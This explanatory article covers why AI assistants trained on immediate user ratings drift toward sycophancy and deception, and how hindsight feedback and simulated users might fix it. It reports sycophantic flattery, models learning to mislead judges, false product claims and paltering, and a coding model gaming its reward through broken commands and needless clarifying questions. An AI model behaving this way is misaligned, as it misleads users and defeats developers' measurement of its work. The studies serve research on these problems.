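# Designing AI assistants for users' long-term outcomes instead of momentary approval

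## Why do users approve of AI help that leaves them worse off?

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn what counts as a good answer largely from people who compare two answers or press a thumbs-up button shortly after reading one. Such a judgment is momentary approval, given before the answer has had any consequences. The long-term outcome is what happens to the user afterwards, such as whether a purchase turns out well, how the user does on an exam without AI, or whether they still have a skill a year later.

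Users often disapprove of AI help that is useless, such as an answer that ignores their question, but they also give high marks to help that does little for them or harms them. The perception-outcome gap is the difference between how helpful people judge AI assistance to be and how much it measurably helps them. This gap matters to developers because they use approval to train assistants and to choose which version to release.

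### How ratings become a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then adjust it, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response. They then adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Developers now also use other training material, such as examples generated from written rules, but human feedback remains central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude.

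The scores usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning the comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealized case, training multiplies the assistant's original odds of producing A rather than B by e^(β × 0.41), where β stands for how hard the developer optimizes.

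Suppose A agrees with a user's mistake, B corrects it, and the assistant agrees 20% of the time before training. With β at 5, the raters' modest lean toward A multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.6, so the trained assistant agrees roughly 65% of the time. These numbers are invented, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mechanism mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is wrong.

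Shapira and colleagues also looked for this bias toward agreement in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or disputes a previous reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The researchers then had an assistant write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the top score. On the prompts where agreement scored higher, optimizing harder by choosing from more responses made the selected response more likely to endorse the error, though it made a correction more likely on the rest.

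User ratings are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking something well once people make the measure their target. Ratings carry information about usefulness, but an assistant under strong pressure to earn high ratings will also produce whatever else raters like.

### How ratings decide which version ships

Training usually produces several candidate versions, and a company has to choose one. Companies often do this with an A/B test, in which they give different versions to different groups of users and compare the groups' ratings and usage.

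OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user ratings misled the company in both training and testing in April 2025. In an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and users in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and released the update based on the positive user results.

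OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

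Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, add that the failed version had also won on usage in its A/B test, where people were more likely to return to it daily. They also report that the restored version, from late March, was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic, so returning to it did not undo the problem.

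It is less clear how much the thumbs data contributed to the problem. OpenAI lists it among several changes that may have contributed, alongside work on memory and fresher data, but reports no result for the thumbs data alone. One reason to suspect it is a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy gets worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a response that shares it. Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. The evidence that ratings failed as a launch check is firmer, because OpenAI had both a warning from its testers and favorable numbers from its users, and relied on the numbers when it decided to launch.

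### Why approval departs from outcome

Users often cannot check the answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing these judges without making it better at the tasks. The judges' false positive rate, which is how often they judged incorrect output to be correct, rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. These models date from 2024, but the tendency toward agreement that Shapira and colleagues measured in 2026 is a similar reason to be cautious about what high scores mean.

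A user may also understand an answer but be unable to predict its consequences. Any rating that depends on such a prediction is foresight feedback, and it is only as reliable as the prediction. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated Claude interactions for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or script personal decisions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm than to the average conversation.

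The pattern changed where transcripts contained signs that the harm had happened. When users had acted on the assistant's scripts or adopted its value judgments, often expressing regret, approval was well below average. When they had adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. These data are observational, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so they do not show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

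In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one interaction with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. According to the study's 2025 preprint, participants in two of the experiments still rated the sycophantic assistant's responses as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return to it. The same experiments therefore showed both approval and harm, but the harm was a stated intention, and the researchers did not follow participants to see whether they made up with the other person.

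Users also like help that saves them effort. For many tasks that is the whole point of asking, but it leaves users worse off when they needed the practice. They can't see this from the answer, which is correct and immediate, and they only notice later that they didn't build the skill.

### What happens when the help stops

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured that last harm in three randomized trials with 1,222 participants. Randomized trials assign people by chance to use the tool or to join a control group without it, so a later difference between the groups is unlikely to result from who was in them. The outcome was performance on an unaided test, which participants took without AI to measure what they could do alone.

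In Experiment 1, Liu and colleagues recruited 354 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, to work through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem. Because pay did not depend on correct answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

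| Experiment | People analyzed | Share of unaided problems solved (AI group / control) | Difference in SD | Share of unaided problems skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 0.57 / 0.74 | −0.45 | 0.20 / 0.11 |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 0.71 / 0.77 | −0.20 | 0.10 / 0.07 (not significant) |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 / 0.89 | −0.42 | 0.08 / 0.01 |

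The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual scores spread. Researchers divide a difference in averages by the SD to compare results from tests with different scales. A gain of 0.25 SD moves a median student to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.20 SD moves one to about the 42nd.

The gap measured in Experiment 1 is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The researchers acknowledge this flaw, which left more of the weaker participants in the AI group than in the control group.

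Liu and colleagues corrected this flaw in Experiment 2, with 667 new participants. They based exclusions on a pretest of three easy problems that everyone solved alone, and this removed similar shares of both groups. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions it had already seen, then removed it before the test so that both groups lost something on the screen. The gap in solved problems shrank to six percentage points but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant, so the evidence that AI help makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores. Both effects appeared in Experiment 3, which tested reading comprehension with a smaller sample and a broader definition of skipping that included any answer given in under five seconds.

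The averages for Experiment 2 include people who had the assistant but didn't use it, so they show the effect of being offered the tool, known as the intent-to-treat effect. Of the 308 people in the AI group, 189 said they had mainly asked for answers, 82 said they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 37 reported no use. On the unaided test, those who asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, and those who didn't use the assistant solved 89%.

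The comparison cannot establish that asking for hints protects people, because access to the assistant was assigned at random but participants chose how to use it. The non-users practiced without AI, much as the control group did, yet scored well above the control group's 0.77. Most likely they were abler or keener to begin with. The three types of user did not differ significantly on the pretest, but a test with only three one-step problems is poor at detecting such differences.

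All three experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and participants took the test immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months of use. Liu and colleagues also did not ask participants how much they liked the assistant, so their trials measure only the outcome side of the perception-outcome gap. But an earlier experiment in Turkish high schools also found lower unaided scores after practice with a chatbot.

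### Where a developer can intervene

To make approval follow outcomes more closely, developers can change when they ask users for feedback. A thumbs-up during a chat can't reflect regret over a message the user hasn't sent yet. Asking some weeks later could capture that regret, but developers would wait longer for feedback and get fewer replies.

Developers can also show raters simulated consequences of the advice, as some researchers do, so that raters can judge the outcome without guessing it or waiting for it.

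Developers also choose which metric to use when deciding between versions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It still tracked whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the grounds that they come back to what is useful. The failed GPT-4o update had done well on that measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a company memo in October set the goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

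A developer can change how the product behaves, for example by having it offer a hint before a solution. Liu and colleagues think the results for users who sought hints make this worth testing. But they expect such features to help only slightly while a full answer is still easy to get, and they would rather developers changed what they train assistants to do.

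## What changes when people judge advice after seeing its consequences?

Someone who rates a shopping assistant right after the chat has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and much of what they know about the product came from the assistant. This rating is called foresight feedback, and the assistant can raise it by giving better advice or by making the customer too optimistic. With hindsight feedback, people rate the assistant after seeing the real or simulated outcome, so they no longer have to guess.

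*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version published July 2026) turned this idea into a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. In an earlier workshop version, the researchers had already argued on theoretical grounds that simply delaying feedback would help. But letting people act on bad advice so that they can rate it is hard to justify, so the method uses a world model to simulate what a user would do with the advice and what would follow. The rater sees the simulated result before giving a rating.

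### Why a lie stops paying

Liang and colleagues separate the conversation from the period afterwards, when the user acts. Only what happens afterwards counts toward the user's utility:

U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

The conversation ends at step k, and N is the number of later steps that count. At each step t, s_t is the state of the world, a_t is what the user does, and r is how good that is for the user. θ stands for the user's preferences, which the assistant does not know at the start. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

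Events can unfold in many ways, so the researchers work with expected utility, EU(s, z; θ). This is the average utility over everything that could follow when the world is in state s and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind z. In a shop, s includes which televisions have 8K resolution, a very sharp picture format, and z includes which ones the shopper thinks have it. There are two ways to estimate what the conversation was worth:

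Foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b(s | z) is the user's belief about the world, given their state of mind z, and P(s | w) is the world model's estimate, given its information w.

In the foresight value, the user's state of mind z influences what the user will do, which is appropriate because advice works by changing decisions. But z also influences the user's beliefs about the world, so an assistant can raise the foresight value just by convincing the shopper that a set has 8K. In the hindsight value, z influences only the decision, and the facts come from the world model. A false claim can still change what the shopper buys, but it can't change whether the set has 8K in the simulation.

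This works only if w does not depend on what the assistant told the user. When the world model is a language model, researchers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Otherwise, the world model might simulate a TV with 8K resolution because the assistant said it had it, and the assistant would again be rewarded for lying.

Even an inaccurate world model can remove the reward for lying, because what the assistant tells the user doesn't affect the model's errors. But those errors can cause other harm. For example, if the world model wrongly shows one brand's TVs as having 8K resolution, training will reward the assistant for recommending that brand.

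The separation is also less complete in practice than in the definitions. The rater sees the conversation along with the simulated outcome, so a charming reply may still raise the rating somewhat. And the definitions hold the user's preferences θ fixed, so they don't cover assistants that change what the user wants.

### How far ahead the rater has to look

A simulation has to stop at some point, so it can miss consequences that arrive later. In their appendix, Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the error from stopping after N steps. They assume that rewards lie between a minimum and a maximum and that the discount factor γ is below 1. They also assume that the rater makes some mistakes but is more likely to choose the better of two outcomes when the difference is larger, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

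Let D be the difference in value between outcomes A and B when everything that follows counts. The chance that the rater prefers A then lies between

σ(c × (D − m)) and σ(c × (D + m)), where m = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The function σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and c measures how consistently the rater picks the better outcome. Each extra step of hindsight multiplies the margin m by γ. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from −1 to 1, the margin is 18 with no hindsight, about 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. With enough steps, the rater's choices get arbitrarily close to those of a rater who has seen everything.

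The theorem covers only the error from stopping early. It gives no guarantee when the simulated steps are wrong, and none about what an assistant learns from the ratings. It matters more for slow outcomes, such as a lost skill, than for the purchases that Liang and colleagues simulated, where buyers soon find out whether the product suits them.

### How hindsight reorders the replies

The researchers gave each shopping trip a utility score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $400 and the shopper pays $500, the utility is 400/500, or 0.8.

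The table applies this rule to a shopper who needs 8K and believes whatever the assistant says. The last three columns show what the shopper would think the visit was worth, depending on how much they had learned.

| Stock and reply | Shopper's choice | Right after the chat | After learning whether the purchase has 8K | After seeing details of every set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set has 8K; the assistant says one does | Buys it | 1 | −1 | −1 |
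| No set has 8K; the assistant says so | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets at $400 and $500 have 8K; the assistant mentions only the $500 set | Pays $500 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sets at $400 and $500 have 8K; the assistant mentions both | Pays $400 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Right after the chat, the shopper rates the lie 1 and the truth 0. Once they learn that the new television lacks 8K, their rating of the lie falls to −1, below the truth's 0. But they can't tell from their own purchase that they overpaid, so the replies about the $400 and $500 sets still tie. The shopper can rank those two replies correctly only after seeing what else was for sale.

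Liang and colleagues tested partial hindsight, in which the rater gets limited information about the outcome, as a real buyer would, and oracle hindsight, in which the rater gets all of it. They report a case where partial hindsight failed in the way the table suggests. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable ones at $950 and $770. After training with partial hindsight, the assistant said only the $950 machine qualified, and the customer bought it. Under the researchers' rule, that purchase is worth about 0.81.

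### Training assistants in a simulated shop

Liang and colleagues built three simulated advice services, for shopping, restaurants and online courses. Every scenario has three options, each with a price and eight features that may be present, absent or unspecified. The assistant sees all of this information, but the customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about the rest.

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and served as the world model in the main experiments. It also acted as the judge, picking which of two shops had given better service. It chose right after the conversations for the RLHF version, but for the RLHS version it was first shown what the customer's decision had led to. No human rated anything during training in either version, although the larger model's choices mostly matched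 people's in a small check.

Each advice setting had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and a separate set of 1,200 test scenarios. Running the judge required four graphics processors. Generating the comparisons took more than two days and training took another one or two, much less time than waiting for real customers to see how their purchases turned out.

The researchers trained the assistants with two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) follows the usual RLHF recipe with a reward model, moving the assistant in small steps as it writes new replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It works through a fixed collection of compared replies, making the winners more likely and the losers less likely. For each pair, it tries to reduce this quantity:

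−ln σ(λ × [ln(p(W) / p₀(W)) − ln(p(L) / p₀(L))])

Here p(W) and p(L) are the probabilities the assistant gives to the winning and losing replies, and p₀ marks the original model's probabilities for the same replies. The number λ controls how strongly training keeps the assistant close to its original behavior.

The next table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop. The researchers converted the simulated customers' five-point ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, to match utility.

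| Training | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers gave almost perfect ratings while buying the wrong things. The lowest possible score for a purchase is −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of visits ended with an unsuitable product. PPO did more damage than DPO, perhaps because an assistant that keeps writing new replies during training has more chances to find ones that the reward model scores highly.

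Partial hindsight brought utility above zero with both algorithms. Even perfect advice earns 0 when no option is suitable, so the best possible average was below 1, which makes the 0.18 less low than it looks. With Llama-3-8B, ratings and outcomes also diverged under RLHF in the restaurant and course settings, and RLHS improved the outcomes.

The third row of the table shows a test of the claim that the world model doesn't need to be very accurate. Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own model, which simulated outcomes less accurately. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which was still far above the result with immediate feedback.

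### What immediate feedback had taught

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the RLHF-trained assistants to see how their answers had changed. For the cheapest product in each scenario, the researchers varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed it was there 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the product data did not specify the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

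The researchers also estimated what the model treated as true, using the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that RLHF had weakened the link between what the model treated as true and what it told customers, more than it had confused the model about the products. If so, giving the assistant better product data would not fix the problem.

Some of the harm came from paltering, or misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Holding other kinds of misleading language constant, paltering was associated with a 0.49 drop in utility before RLHF. Afterwards the drop was 0.89, larger than the drop for unverified claims. A judge who sees only the conversation has to notice what the assistant left out, but a judge who also knows the outcome can mark the reply down because the purchase was bad, even without noticing the omission.

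The study strengthens the case that immediate feedback caused the problem in this shop. But it uses models and scenarios from the same research group, and its main experiments do not include an assistant trained with hindsight.

### Do real people notice the difference?

Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama-3-8B assistants, trained with DPO, on 200 people in the United States. They split participants evenly across 10 shopping scenarios and randomly assigned half to the RLHF assistant and half to the RLHS one. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked the assistant about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers then chose to keep or return the product.

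| Assistant | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| RLHS | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The RLHF and RLHS assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that compared them in an A/B test on such ratings would find no real difference, or might even prefer the one that left people worse off. After buyers learned what they had bought, the RLHF assistant's rating fell by more than a full point, while the RLHS assistant's barely changed. The gap in utility is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large.

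Immediate ratings were also more informative for the RLHS assistant. They rose with true utility among its users, but showed no significant relationship with it among users of the RLHF assistant. This suggests that hindsight training could also make ordinary thumbs-up data more useful, because users would more often have good reason to be satisfied when they said they were.

The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than one might expect from the number of participants. The assistants' answers were written in advance, so people who asked the same question in the same scenario got the same reply. Adding participants measures reactions to those replies more precisely, but the comparison between the assistants still rests on 10 scenarios. RLHS consistently came out ahead across them.

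The consequences were also mild. Most participants finished in about five minutes, and the bad news was a message about a product they had never really wanted. Someone who had paid for a real television and waited for delivery might have been angrier or blamed the manufacturer.

### Did the honesty carry over to other tasks?

Training on shopping tasks changed how Llama-3-8B answered unrelated questions. TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, includes tests for hallucination, which means presenting invented or unsupported information as fact. The original model averaged 0.44 on these tests, the RLHF version 0.43, and the RLHS version 0.50.

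Most of that gain came from answering questions, where accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.52 with RLHS, and summarizing, where it rose from 0.42 to 0.51. Scores for dialogue and multiple-choice questions rose by only 0.01 and 0.02. In a test with private email addresses, the original model refused to answer 62% of the time, compared with 58% after RLHF and 71% after RLHS.

Sycophancy hardly changed on TrustLLM, which measures how much a model's answers shift when the user states a different preference. The original model scored 0.685, the RLHF version 0.700 and the RLHS version 0.667, where lower is better. Liang and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

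On HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark, RLHF cut question-answering accuracy from 0.57 to 0.50, while RLHS left it at 0.58. Hindsight therefore mainly prevented a loss of accuracy there. The broader pattern is still encouraging because the assistants had trained only on shopping. But such benchmarks test whether answers are true or discreet, and nobody measured whether people made better decisions with them.

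### Would it work for a current assistant?

Llama-2-7B was released in 2023 and Llama-3-8B in 2024, and both are far smaller than the models behind today's leading assistants. No other group appears to have published a replication with these models or larger ones. A stronger model could simulate consequences better, as Liang and colleagues expect, but it might also be better at pleasing a judge in ways the simulation does not penalize.

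The experiments also compare hindsight with a very simple form of RLHF, in which the training signal was the immediate preference of one judge who could not check the assistant's claims. Commercial developers usually combine several signals. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model, about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, that had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgments or decisions. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not substantially change how often this happened. A developer who already trains for honesty may therefore have a smaller problem than the simulated shop did, and less to gain from hindsight.

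Each shopper had one absolute requirement, and the product list showed whether a purchase met it. Advice about leaving a job is harder to score. The person may have several aims, weigh them differently a year later, and never find out what would have happened if they had stayed. A world model can still produce a plausible outcome, but there is no equivalent of the product list to check it against. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more adaptive simulations, and that people can value the same outcome differently.

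Even in the shop, the results depend on a utility rule the researchers chose. Suppose the cheapest set has 8K with probability p, and no cheaper suitable set exists. Buying it has an average utility of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so it beats leaving the shop only if p is above 50%. If the shopper could return an unsuitable set at a loss of 0.2 instead of 1, buying would be worthwhile whenever p was above about 17%. The researchers trained the assistants on the judge's comparisons rather than this rule, but the rule does affect how cautious a good assistant should be.

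Hindsight can also miss bad advice when people do nothing. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If an assistant wrongly told them that no television had 8K, they would leave with a utility of 0 and never learn that they could have had 1. This feedback penalizes false hope more reliably than false discouragement, so it could push an assistant toward being too negative.

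### Learning from what users do next

Simulation is unnecessary when the user's next action already reveals something about the advice. For example, someone who runs code and gets an error will often come back and complain. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses that next message as hindsight.

Their method requires no ratings. It runs the model over its earlier reply twice, once with the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added. For each word, or piece of a word, it then calculates a learning signal:

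A = ln(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Suppose the user asked for a yes or no and the assistant added an explanation. If the user complains, the extra words become less likely on the second run. A word whose probability falls from 50% to 10% gets a signal of ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and training makes the model less likely to write it. Words that become more likely get a positive signal.

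Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on a set of difficult math and coding prompts.

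This hindsight comes from real people, but it covers only what they have learned by their next message. A follow-up can show that the code crashed or the format was wrong, but it will rarely show that an investment lost money or a student failed an exam. Users who believe a false answer may reply with thanks, and the method could then reinforce that answer. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the dataset also had no follow-up. The researchers had to exclude these, and they can't tell whether the users got what they needed or gave up.

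Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its commercial coding model, Composer, on users' later behavior. It collects billions of tokens (small units of text) from users' interactions with the model, turns them into reward signals, retrains the model and checks the new version for regressions. The full cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

One of its measures is whether users keep the assistant's edits in their code, which depends on how useful the edits prove as well as how good they look. According to a summary by daily.dev, a site that collects articles for programmers, edits persisted 2.28% more often after this training and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and an edit that users keep can still contain an undiscovered bug.

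The model also learned to exploit the reward signal. It produced broken commands, which avoided negative rewards, and it delayed edits by asking unnecessary questions, since users can't reject an edit the model never made. Training on feedback from users' real behavior therefore needs some penalty for unhelpful caution, or an assistant can avoid negative rewards by doing less.

Waiting for users to report how personal advice turned out would miss most of the outcomes. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant had already distorted someone's actions or beliefs. They found signs of distorted actions, such as sending a message that felt inauthentic and regretting it, in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048%. The real rates are probably higher, because people who regret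 following advice may never return to say so.

Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, even after some had lost money or damaged relationships. Asking these users to rate the advice later would not necessarily make their ratings more accurate, because they had seen the consequences without connecting them to the advice. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users periodically and that developers train on long-term outcomes. Check-ins would reach more people than waiting for complaints, but for users with false beliefs, they would also have to include new facts.

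## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Simulated users reply in seconds and cost a few cents per conversation, so a developer can run thousands of conversations to the end and train on how they turned out. But the assistant can't learn from anything the simulation leaves out. For example, if simulated users never get bored, training won't penalize the assistant for asking them ten questions.

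### Rewarding a reply for how the conversation ends

Ordinary RLHF scores each reply by itself, which favors answering at once over asking what the user wants. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead credited each reply with what it led to later in the conversation:

1. The assistant writes a candidate reply to a conversation in progress.
2. A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. It knows the user's goal, which the assistant has to work out.
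3. The researchers score the whole conversation, including the finished work.
4. They average the scores over several simulated continuations and credit the average to the candidate reply.
5. They train the assistant with PPO or DPO to produce replies with higher averages.

The reward for a reply m is therefore:

MR(m) = average of R(h + m + f) over simulated continuations f

Here h is the conversation so far, and R is the score of the complete conversation:

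R = S − min(κ × tokens, 1) + J

S compares the finished work with a reference, such as the correct solution to a math problem. The middle term penalizes long conversations, and κ sets how heavily length counts. J is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was.

In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant immediately wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained assistant first asked about the user's preferences, and its final code passed every test. A judge who saw only the first replies preferred the immediate code, but the reward based on simulated continuations was higher for the questions.

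Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on editing documents, writing code and solving difficult math problems, then compared it with the same model merely instructed to ask questions. One trained version solved 16.5% of the math problems, up from 12.5%, and its pass rate for code was 13.0%, up from 11.0%. Its documents were slightly closer to the reference articles, scoring 36.8 out of 100 for similarity instead of 35.0. GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, so the tests could not show how the assistant would do with people.

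The researchers therefore asked 201 crowd workers to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing, each with CollabLLM, the untrained model or a model instructed to ask questions. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. This gap of 17.6 percentage points appears to be the 17.6% rise in satisfaction that the paper reports. Sessions with CollabLLM were also 10.4% shorter than with the untrained model and 15.6% shorter than with the model instructed to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones.

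Participants rated their documents as soon as they finished, so their ratings still measure momentary approval, though of a longer exchange. The study didn't track whether the personal statements led to interviews. The training reward also covers only the conversation. In the math task, it credits a correct solution even if the user contributed nothing and couldn't solve the next problem alone, and the length penalty may even favor giving the user the answer. Liang and colleagues' simulated shop went one step beyond the conversation, to the purchase, but developing a skill or a career takes many more steps.

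### How far simulated users are from people

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on math problems or documents. They then had GPT-4o play the user in matching conversations and compared the ratings the assistants received. When GPT-4o played a student without further guidance, its messages averaged nearly 90 words, compared with about 16 for people.

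The researchers then gave GPT-4o a profile of each person's habits, such as how often they asked for clarification. In tutoring, this cut its messages to about 24 words. The profiles also brought the ratings closer to people's, as measured by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across groups of similar conversations, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. But the profiles came from the same conversations that GPT-4o was imitating, and a developer would not have those conversations for new users.

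A developer choosing among the nine assistants cares most about how they rank. In tutoring, simulated and real users ranked them similarly, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.97, and simulators without profiles did about as well as those with them. In document creation, the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.47. Real users had rated seven of the nine assistants between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10, so there was little difference to detect. Simulated users can probably identify a clearly worse assistant, but they are a poor guide to which of several good ones is best. Developers often have to make that harder choice when comparing two candidate versions.

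One reason for the mismatch is that the models playing users were trained as assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the users' side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked for the answer. A convincing user would not supply it. GPT-4o stayed in the user role 39% of the time, compared with 94% for UserLM-8b.

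The choice of simulator also changed how well an assistant scored. On 65 coding and math tasks, GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. No people attempted these tasks, so the lower score is not necessarily the more accurate one. UserLM-8b left out about 24% of the information in the tasks, while GPT-4o left out 15%, and an assistant can't reliably solve a problem that the user hasn't fully described.

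*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench, a test of AI agents that handle flight bookings and store orders. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which volunteered more details and pushed back less when something went wrong. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b and other specialized simulators than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' poor instruction-following rather than greater realism.

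Automatic scores for how a conversation ended were also unreliable. When people judged the conversations that τ-bench's own check had marked as failures, they rated 70.6% of them successful. This matters for any method that rewards how a conversation ends, because a realistic simulated user helps little if the final score is wrong.

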